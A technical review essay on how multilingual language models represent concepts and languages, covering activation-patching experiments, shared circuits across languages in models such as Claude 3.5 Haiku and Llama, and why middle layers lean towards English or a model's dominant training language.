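A translation prompt tests only the first token of a word, so Dumas and colleagues also had the model write whole definitions. Their prompt lists words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". They replaced the model's state at the last word in the list with an averaged state for another concept, and the model defined that concept instead.

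They scored each definition by turning it into a vector with a separate model and measuring how close that vector was to the average vector of BabelNet's definitions. The definitions from averaged states scored at least as well as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself. States taken from translation prompts worked about as well as those from definition prompts, which suggests that the model represents a word's concept similarly in both tasks. A vague definition can probably score well on this measure, so I would put more weight on the translation results.

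The gain from averaging in the translation test also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. Gemma 2 2B was tested only on definitions, with similar results. The effect therefore extends beyond Llama 2, although all of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

### How much a usable average proves

The results are strong evidence against the extreme entangled hypothesis, in which each language has its own unrelated code for every concept. But they don't show that the concept's hidden state is free of language. Patching in a single German word had already worked with the German part fully present, so later layers can evidently produce Chinese despite it. Averaging also cancels some of the language part before it reaches those layers. The original state could have been clearly recognisable as German in either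 case, so these results don't settle whether the middle layers keep that information.

Averaging would also hide a lot of entanglement between concept and language. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how well the sum describes representations in the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For words on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance between representations and the language for 25.7 percent. The other 29.6 percent depended on the combination of concept and language, which the sum cannot express.

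If the same shares held in Llama 2, and the language and mixed parts were unrelated across five languages, averaging over the five would cut each of those parts to a fifth of its variance, about 5 and 6 points. The concept part would stay at 44.7 and make up 80 percent of what was left. The averaging test could therefore succeed even if concept and language were entangled in almost a third of the original variance. These parts would cancel less well for related languages such as German and Dutch, but the test could still succeed.

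*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows this cancelling in individual features. When the researchers averaged the feature activations for an English description and its Chinese translation, a feature that only the English text had activated dropped out.

Swapping only the language part gives better evidence that it is separate from the concept. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found a 92-dimensional subspace that encodes the output language at layer 30 of a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Replacing only this subspace with its counterpart from a prompt with another output language redirected the answer about two thirds of the time, while replacing the rest of the hidden state never did. But patching the subspace into a corrupted prompt recovered only about 40 percent of the lost accuracy,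 so it is not the whole mechanism. Layer 30 is also well past the depth at which Dumas and colleagues found the output language already present.

The language parts are not fully independent of one another either. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 28 pairs of languages from the output vocabularies of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions reflected how closely related the languages were. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its output probabilities but gave only limited control over the text it wrote.

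These overlaps must have some cause other than lack of room, such as uneven training data. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a space can keep the same relations among concepts in every language, and place translations closest together, with extra dimensions that grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of languages. The construction in the proof attaches a language vector to each concept vector, much like the sum above, and needs only 30 extra dimensions for 7,000 languages.

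Patching between languages can also work when no single model has learned both. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, trained a single rotation to line up the hidden states of an English-only model with those of a German-only model. They then patched rotated English states into the German model on questions about capital cities, and in most cases the answer changed to the English model's capital. Texts in different languages describe much the same world, and separate models seem to arrange it in similar ways. Dumas and colleagues found that within one model the patch works without rotation, so the languages share directions as well as the arrangement.

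### Harder words and a stricter average

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ran an improved version of the averaging test. They used 398 nouns with human translations, including abstract and rare ones such as "afterworld", and scored the whole word, not just its first token. They also excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, which removes the flaw with Chinese. For a French-to-English prompt, the average covered 42 language pairs.

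They mainly studied EuroLLM-1.7B, using 26 snapshots from different points in training. For most language pairs, translating from the averaged state was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training. So the result of Dumas and colleagues still holds when the average excludes the answer language.

The gain from averaging looks less impressive after a manual check. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM sometimes chose "avocado" when the dataset expected "lawyer". Other languages use separate words for the two, so the average contains only the "lawyer" meaning. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, and patching led it to write "tower". In these cases averaging clarified the intended meaning or stopped the model from copying, but did not make it better at translating. The same may explain part of the gain in Llama 2.

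Averaging also did worse than ordinary translation on the rarest words from French and Spanish, probably because the model had never learned to represent them similarly across languages. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt". The gains from averaging were largest when the output language was English, then Chinese, then Russian.

Körner and colleagues also tried a state from a prompt that only copies an English word. For answers in Chinese and Russian, it worked no better than the average state from many prompts without English, and sometimes worse. If the model had to translate every word into English first, the English state should have worked better. The comparison is a bit unfair because the English state came from only one prompt. In OLMo-2 7B, which learned almost entirely from English text, the English state did generally work better, so a model's training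 languages affect how neutral its concept space is.

### Concepts that languages don't share

Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 easily pictured things, which are probably the easiest case. In Mathewson's translation model, words for people and natural phenomena were the most similar across languages, with average scores of 0.77 and 0.72, and pronouns and words like "this" were the least similar, at 0.45. Languages divide up pronouns differently, for example by whether "we" includes the listener.

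Dumas and colleagues give "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as an example of a kind of concept they did not test. The averaging test does not really apply to it because other languages have no equivalent words to average. One could still patch the German state alone into a Chinese definition prompt and see whether the model describes the feeling or just writes about loneliness.

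The nearest evidence concerns words for emotions. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, compared Korean and English adjectives in models trained on both languages. They measured how similar each word was to its closest neighbour in the other language. Words with no one-word equivalent had weaker matches than other words in 94 percent of the 4,000 Korean-to-English comparisons and 97 percent of the English-to-Korean ones. They used representations from only the first or last layers and did no activation patching, so the middle layers might still build a usable concept for such a word.

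The part of a representation that encodes a concept can work in every language and still carry associations from the particular languages in the training text, even for ordinary concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models that were alike except that some learned only English and others also learned one of eight other languages. They measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts on scales such as red to white, where learning Chinese might move "wedding dress" toward red. The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than English-only models with different random starting values differed from each other, and the gap was largest in the middle layers.

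## Do different languages run through the same circuits?

Activation patching can separate a concept from the language of the answer, but it does not reveal the steps in between. Those steps form a circuit, which consists of the features, neurons or attention heads that together produce a behaviour, and the connections between them. A model could represent "small" the same way in English and French but use separate mechanisms to find opposites in each language.

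### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Their three prompts ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and each stops at the quotation mark that opens the answer. The three graphs have much the same steps:

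1. At the word for "small", early features respond to its meaning, in particular to the idea of size. In the French prompt, the model also joins the fragments of "contraire" (opposite), which activates features that work in many languages.
2. At the last token, features in the first few layers pick up the language of the text. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document.
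3. In the middle layers, also at the last token, antonym features become active. Together with "small", they lead to features that promote words for "large" in many languages.
4. These features and the language cues activate output features for one language, such as a feature for saying "large" in Chinese.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. The model handles the operation and the operand with features that respond in many languages. Each language has its own cues and output features, but these are connected in the same way across languages.

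The circuits are only partly shared. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. So a feature can be active in every language but have much influence in only one or two. But pruning probably exaggerates the difference, because a feature just above the cutoff in English and just below it in Chinese counts as missing from the Chinese graph.

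The example is also hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The example is good evidence that the model can solve a problem this way, but we can infer little from it about how often the model does so.

### Replacing one part at a time

Because a graph describes the stand-in model rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues tested the three parts in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features and activated a substitute group from another prompt.

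| Part replaced | Where | Substitute features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | last token, middle layers | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | the word for "small", early layers | heat, from an English prompt | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | last token, first few layers | cues for another language | a word for "large" in the new language |

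The synonym features came from the English prompt "A synonym of 'small' is", but the model gave a French synonym. If French had its own mechanism for such questions, these features should have had no useful effect, or perhaps have produced an English word. They therefore specify what to do with the word but not the language of the answer. The features for saying "large" also became weaker, as the graph predicted.

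The substitution worked only when the synonym features were much more active than normal. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times their activity in the English prompt, and the answer switched at about four times. At normal strength, parts of the antonym mechanism that the graph misses may outweigh the synonym features. The answer switched at a similar strength in all three languages, which is some of the better evidence for a shared operation, because French and Chinese would probably need stronger activation if the English-derived features fitted their circuits badly.

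The operand experiment resembles the one in which Dumas and colleagues made a model translate a different word, but Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the group of features that the graph marked as most influential, not a whole hidden state. They left unchanged many features that seem to respond only to the words "small" and "hot". The swap still worked in French and Chinese, so much of the information that later layers use must come from the general idea of size or heat.

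Changing the language cues left the operation and the operand intact. Together with the earlier evidence, this indicates that the operation, operand and language can vary independently, at least for this question.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, without a transcoder. The 54 prompts asked for the opposites of six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages. For each neuron, they measured how well its contribution to the answer distinguished, for example, the Hindi prompts from the rest.

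Hundreds of neurons distinguished languages, and tens distinguished the word in the question or its scale, such as temperature. One neuron in layer 14 of 32 perfectly separated the hot and cold prompts from all the others. The language neurons were spread across all depths of the model, with a large peak in the final layers. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, and neurons for scales were only in the middle layers.

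This matches the layout in Claude 3.5 Haiku except for the antonym operation. Arora and colleagues found no neuron that represented "antonym" on every prompt, although they did find such a neuron for "capital" in a task about state capitals. Llama may spread the antonym operation over many neurons, or carry it out through attention, which their neuron circuits do not break down. Some of the language neurons probably matched a language by coincidence, since each language had only six prompts. For instance, an automatic labeller described one of the German neurons as responding to statements of inability.

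### Features that a text shares with its translation

To find out how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set A of features active anywhere in a paragraph and the set B of those active anywhere in its translation, and computed

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose an English paragraph about a volcano activates features for eruptions, ash, danger, the end of a sentence and English articles. Its French translation activates the first four and one for French articles. The two texts share four features out of six, an overlap of 0.67. A French paragraph about tennis might activate features for tennis, winning, the end of a sentence and French articles.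 It shares one feature out of eight with the English text, an overlap of 0.125. Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline because some features are active in almost any text.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, and considers this consistent with detokenization followed by retokenization. Overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different writing system from Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

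The measure ignores how strongly a feature responds and whether it affects the output. In the antonym prompts, for example, half of the 20 features active in every language were missing from at least one pruned graph. Claude's translations may also follow the originals more closely than a human translator's would, which would raise the overlap. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, because they may differ in other ways.

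How much languages share inside a model depends on more than the model's size. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped hidden states into clusters and checked whether English sentences and their Mandarin translations activated the same ones. Sharing was strongest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama 3.1 and absent in GPT-2, their English-only comparison. Their main Qwen and Llama models both have 8 billion parameters, so the gap between those two more likely reflects differences in training. Harrasse and colleagues studied the effect of training by applying transcoders to models they had trained on chosen mixtures of languages.

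### English as the default output

Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for saying "large" respond in many languages, but their direct connections to the output often boost "large" or "big" more than the equivalents in other languages. Non-English answers depend more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French.

In the English prompt, the quotation mark has only weak and mixed direct effects on the features for saying "large" in English. It promotes the word mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have made it less likely. One of these features promotes words for "large" in Romance languages like French and suppresses them in other languages, most of all in English.

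Some made-up scores show why this makes English the default. If the shared features add 3 points to "large" and 1 to "grand", "large" wins when there are no language cues. In a French text, the French feature adds 4 points to "grand" and subtracts 3 from "large", so "grand" wins 5 to 0. In an English text, "large" is already ahead, so the quotation mark only has to keep the French feature off.

The same mechanism could explain some of what the logit lens showed in Llama 2. If the direct connections of multilingual features favour English words, the lens will show English until the features for the target language take effect. The model would not need to translate into English, which fits the interpretation that Wendler and colleagues preferred. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that the middle-layer features are multilingual but that English is still privileged.

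This part of the account is less certain than the swap results because it relies on connection strengths in the graphs. It also comes from one model, and Llama 2 may not have the same arrangement of suppressing features.

### Subjects and verbs

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't fully explain a middle step of the antonym circuit. That step, from "antonym" to "large", seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. Lindsey and colleagues call this a counterexample to their own method. Studies of individual heads can explain some of what is missing, and many of them concern grammar.

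*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" after "executive" and "have" after "executives". Patching pointed to one attention head in layer 13. At the end of the prompt, this head writes a vector into the residual stream whose position along a single direction depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron in the same layer's MLP then reads that vector. The neuron promotes words like "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and words like "is" and "has" when its value is negative.

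The model relied on the same attention head for Spanish sentences as for English ones. To test whether the head also carried the same signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated the direction for grammatical number from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The predicted verb changed from singular to plural. Subtracting the direction changed it from plural to singular, and the model's other top predictions hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of a shared circuit than finding the same head in both languages, because one head could carry a different signal in each.

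The circuits differed near the output, where the last MLP contributed more in Spanish and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. The larger Gemma 7B and the newer Gemma 2 2B had heads with the same function, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish prediction only when the subject was plural. The study covered one family of models and two languages that both mark number on verbs, so it could not show what happens when languages have different grammatical requirements.

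Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, addressed this with 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts name a verb and a pronoun and leave the model to supply the verb's form. For every attention head, they copied its output from a run with the right pronoun into a run with another one, and measured

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_wrong) / (Δ_right − Δ_wrong)

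Δ is the score of the right verb ending minus the score of the competing one. If Δ is 4 with the right pronoun, −4 with the wrong pronoun, and −2 after patching one head, that head's recovery is 2/8, or 0.25. The recoveries of all heads form a map, and Gidi and colleagues correlated these maps between languages within each model.

The maps were clearly similar among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, but much less similar between those languages and the four whose verbs do not change in the tested cases, such as Swedish and Chinese. These comparisons need a simpler measure, the rise in the score of the correct form alone, because a verb that does not change has no competing ending.

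English has features of both groups because its verb changes in "she speaks" but not in "I speak" or "they speak". Its map moved closer to those of the 24 languages when the prompt required the "-s" form. So whether two languages share this circuit seems to depend much more on whether the verb in the sentence has to agree with its subject than on which languages they are.

Gidi and colleagues also report that the heads two languages share divide their attention in nearly the same way, with a similarity of about 0.93. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because they describe each head with only three numbers (attention to the pronoun, to the verb's base form and to everything else), and the last is usually by far the largest. The prompts also resemble a grammar exercise more than ordinary text, and the study kept only verbs that the model got right.

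Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features instead of shared heads. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B to detect properties such as gender, number and tense, then used a sparse autoencoder to identify the 32 features that mattered most to each probe. The overlap between languages, calculated like the one for Claude, reached 50 percent, which for two sets of 32 means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

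Removing every feature that was important in at least two languages cut the Llama probes' accuracy to 61 percent on average, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64 percent. The probes therefore rely mostly on a small set of widely shared features. To check that the model itself uses such features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed some of them during translation, which altered the grammar of the output with few side effects.

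### The same heads with different signals

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, studied sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Models solve this with a known circuit. Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining one. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, English and Chinese used mostly the same heads for the same roles. The correlation in how often each head was active was 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and a different task in English.

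Zhang and colleagues then examined two models with the same architecture, one trained on English and one on Chinese, and found nearly the same algorithm in both. Separate training can evidently lead to similar circuits, much as Zhou and colleagues found that separate English and German models arrange facts similarly. So finding the same algorithm in two languages does not show that a model transferred it from one to the other. Showing transfer requires evidence that both languages use the same components.

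Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B on a task about past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. In both languages, the model used a head that copies the verb, but a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English, as were the feed-forward layers that add the ending. Like the verb study by Gidi and colleagues, this suggests a common circuit with extra parts for languages that need them.

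Even a shared head may not receive the same information in every language. An attention head decides how much position d attends to an earlier position s from a score that one can write as a sum:

score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k · (x_d · u_k) · (v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the hidden states at the two positions. Each k is a channel with a strength σ_k and two directions, u_k and v_k. If both states have large components with matching signs along a strong channel's directions, the head attends more to s.

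*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier components write into these channels. Its method removes contributions one by one, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, are what made the head attend to that token.

In the "Susan and Mary" task, the same heads and MLPs recurred across four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to a language, and related languages had more similar circuits. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how much of a computation languages share. It is unclear how far this goes in larger models and what many of the signals mean. In Gemma 2 2B, an automatic procedure found a reliable description for only 31 percent of them.

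In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) examined much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked two-step questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, such as which city is the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. The model has to find "Australia" and then "Canberra". Patching MLP outputs from one language into another had almost the same effect at each depth for every pair of languages. The effects of patching attention varied between pairs, so Kim and colleagues searched for the heads that carry the intermediate answer.

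A general pool of attention heads mattered in all five languages, made up of 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 of the 5,120 in Qwen. Disabling this pool in Llama cut the probability of the right answer to between an eighth and a fifth of its former value in the four languages other than English. In Qwen it fell to between 32 and 43 percent. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it by about 5 percent at most.

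Each of those four languages also had its own pool of heads, with 8 to 31 in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. Disabling a language's own pool lowered the probability by 8 to 28 percent in Llama and by 39 to 61 percent in Qwen. The four pools barely overlap, averaging 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen on the measure Lindsey and colleagues used for features. However, Kim and colleagues set aside the heads that ranked highly in all five languages before they looked for specialised ones, which makes the pools look more separate than they are.

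Many failures in other languages seem to come from how a model uses its general heads rather than from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the general heads. Llama then got 37 to 52 percent of them right, depending on the language, and Qwen 12 to 35 percent. Doubling the output of random heads fixed about 10 percent for Llama and 5 percent for Qwen. The general heads' outputs were almost exactly as large on failed questions as on successful ones, so weak responses don't seem to explain the failures. The outputs may instead point in a slightly wrong direction, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

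## Why do the middle layers lean towards English?

The middle layers of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku process different languages in much the same way, and they also favour English words. A single network may need shared layers to handle many languages, while the lean towards English may come only from the amount of English in the training text. If so, a model trained mostly on Chinese should have shared middle layers that lean towards Chinese, and a model without a main language should have shared middle layers with no clear lean.

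### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, treat the shared space in the middle layers and its lean towards English as two conditions that can be tested separately. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain's temporal lobe combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and so on. They hypothesize that a language model's early layers map every kind of input into one shared space, the middle layers compute there, and the last layers convert the result into the required form.

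Let M(w) be the model's hidden state after it has read a text w. The space is shared if

sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

where sim is a measure of similarity, w′ is a translation of w, and u is an unrelated text in the same language as w′. The space leans towards the model's dominant language if

sim(M(w), e*) > sim(M(w), e°)

where e* is the output vector of the next word in the dominant language and e° is that of the next word in the language of the text. For a Chinese text that means "This paper is so hard to", an English-dominant model's middle layers should be closer to "write" than to 写.

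Wu and colleagues tested whether English and Chinese share representations, using 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They compared hidden states in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mostly from English, Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly even mixture of languages. The hidden states of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers, including in BLOOM.

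When the logit lens was applied to Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. The English phase that Llama 2 had shown on word lists therefore also occurs in ordinary text.

One study estimated how strongly each layer favoured each language, based on how often every token occurs in texts of that language. When the Llama models read Chinese, their layers favoured English until the final ones. In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the model was reading English. This is the best evidence that the middle layers lean towards the dominant language of the training text, rather than towards English in particular.

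In BLOOM's middle layers, no language dominated, and the tokens closest to the hidden states were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. The languages seem to share these layers without a lean towards any one of them, but the logit lens is unreliable on BLOOM and may have missed a lean. The evidence that the layers are shared comes from comparing hidden states directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

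The hypothesis also covers input other than natural language. When Llama 3 completed sums such as "8=5+", its hidden states passed close to the English number words before reaching the numeral. The word and the numeral were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral was more probable. Wu and colleagues report similar results for computer code, and for images and sound in models that accept them. They also used the dominant language to alter middle-layer states, and the output for other kinds of input changed in predictable ways, which shows that later layers use the shared states.

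### Training a model without English

Baichuan-2 and Llama differ in more than their training text. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models on chosen mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and 178 million parameters, on text that was 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent English, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. They trained a fifth on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The researchers built one tokenizer for all the models, using equal amounts of text in the five languages so that it would not favour English.

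The entropy score measures how much languages share a feature. It is 0 for a feature that responds to one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five languages. The score is based on the 100 text samples that activate the feature most. A layer's value is the average score of its features, weighted by how often each feature is active. The two features below are invented examples.

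| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.98 | 1% of tokens |
| French text | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 9% of tokens |

The plain average of the two scores is 0.59, but the weighted average is only 0.28 because the French feature is active nine times as often. A few frequently active features can therefore lower the value of a whole layer, which probably explains part of the drop near the output. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features, mainly in the late layers, that are active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in one language.

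In every 12-layer model the score was low in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle and fell again near the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so the middle layers can be shared across languages without English or any other dominant language. The early scores are low partly because of the method, since many features in the first layers respond to a single token, which usually belongs to one language. A second version of the score, computed on a large general sample of text instead of each feature's top 100, had the same overall shape.

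### Is the shared middle a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a fundamental architectural property, meaning that it comes from the network's design rather than its training text. Their experiment varied the training text and kept the design almost constant, so it shows that the shared space doesn't require English dominance, but not that the architecture is responsible. Showing that would require changing the architecture and keeping the text the same.

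The pattern disappeared in models with only four layers, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. But these models also had fewer than half as many parameters and were trained on different text, a collection of simple synthetic stories in five languages. Depth, parameter count and the simpler text could each explain the missing pattern.

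Evidence from other model designs is more helpful. Muller and colleagues found that the encoder mBERT also has language-specific lower layers and shared upper ones. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* examined models in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to some of them. Routing was language-specific in the early and late layers but much more similar across languages in the middle. The pattern therefore extends beyond the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained.

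However, all of these networks are transformers that learned by predicting text, so the task could explain the pattern as well as the architecture can. Tokens of particular languages go in at the bottom and come out at the top, so only the layers in between are free to use a common form. The content of the texts may matter too, since Zhou and colleagues found similar arrangements of facts even in separate English and German models. If the task and texts are responsible, a different kind of network trained on the same texts would also develop shared middle layers. The finding holds under either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions for new architectures.

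Harrasse and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with a purely architectural explanation. As the English share of the training text rose from 20 to 90 percent, the overlap between English-specific features and those specific to other languages rose from about 77 to 84 percent. In the model with 20 percent English, the non-English languages overlapped more with one another, at 89 percent, than with English, but this difference nearly disappeared at 90 percent English. The researchers infer that training data partly drives the shared space, with other languages converging on English.

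The size of these overlaps is hard to interpret. The paper defines a feature as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3 percent of tokens and at least half of the text samples that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half its samples were in each, which must be rare. The definition as written cannot produce overlaps of 77 to 89 percent, so the researchers must have computed something else. The upward trend may be real, but it is weaker evidence than the entropy curves.

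The models are also very small by current standards, and Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models with more than 10 billion parameters may work differently. But they found much the same curve in Llama-3.2-1B, apart from a jump at the last layer, which they attribute to how that layer's transcoder was trained.

### Which words pass through English

The lean towards English is stronger for some words than for others. Schut and colleagues had each of their four models write 720 sentences and sorted the words by part of speech. They gave GPT-4o the English words that the logit lens showed and asked it to rate the best match from 1 to 5, to decide whether a word had passed through English. Only an exact translation or a close synonym counted. They checked 100 of these ratings by hand.

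Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. When Llama continued a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, the lens showed "fruit", "they" and "growing", but not "and" for the Dutch "en". "Growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, so the model may have settled on the topic well in advance.

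Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that the circuits for predicting articles were mostly specific to one language. This would be expected if the lean belongs to the shared concept space. The French "du" depends on the grammar of the sentence and the gender of the next noun, so a representation shared with Chinese would do little to help predict it.

The overall share of words that passed through English varied a lot between models, as Schut and colleagues report:

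| Model | Training languages | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 67% | 72% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 63% | 71% | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 57% | 58% | 51% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 49% | 50% | 58% | 41% | 50% |

The average share of words routed through English falls steadily as Schut and colleagues' count of training languages rises. This fits the idea that more varied training text weakens the lean towards English. The figures for individual languages fit it less well. Llama routed slightly more of its French and German words through English than its Dutch and Mandarin words, although French and German are among its main training languages and the other two are not. In Aya, Dutch has the highest share although it is one of the 23 training languages. Words spelled the same in Dutch and English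 explain some of that.

Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely on English more because they have less capacity. But Aya, with half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, leans towards English the least of the four models. Because the four differ in training text, size and design, their ranking is only weak evidence for any one cause.

### Models with other dominant languages

Models that learned mainly from Japanese or Chinese allow a more direct test. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp, each with 13 billion parameters. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The researchers used translation, repetition and cloze prompts like those used earlier on Llama 2, with 166 two-character words. They scored a multi-token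 word at each layer by multiplying the probabilities that the lens gave to its tokens in turn.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to three more models on 54 translation tasks. The table combines the two studies.

| Model | Training text | Leading language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
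| Swallow 13B | Llama 2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese and Chinese answers, English for French ones |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 8% not English | English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2's, then a large amount of Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya-23 8B | 23 languages, shares unpublished | English, with several others active |

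In the repetition and cloze tasks with Japanese, English hardly appeared in LLM-jp's middle layers. When the answer had to be in French or Chinese, the language those layers leaned towards depended on the answer language, which a single fixed pivot could not produce. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two main languages uses the one closer to the target language.

Spelling may exaggerate the effect, though. Zhong and colleagues chose words that differ between Japanese and Chinese, such as 原則 and 原则 (principle), but these two share their first character, so a hidden state that predicts only 原 favours both over the English word. The French "principe" and the English "principle" also begin alike. One exception was that when Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones, and Zhong and colleagues could not establish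 why.

Chinese-LLaMA-2 is weaker evidence than Baichuan-2, because Trinley and colleagues illustrate its Chinese lean with translation from English into Chinese, where the answer is Chinese anyway. Baichuan-2's middle layers leaned towards Chinese while it was processing English. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages were active at layers 20 to 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English was still the most probable. Aya's developers describe its training text as balanced but have not published it, so English may have had a larger share than the other languages.

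How strongly the middle layers lean towards English also varies between languages in one model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared the hidden states of Llama 3 8B for 5,000 questions in five languages. The hidden states for different languages started apart, moved towards a shared region close to English and separated again near the output, but those for Japanese and Korean did not fully join the others even in the middle layers.

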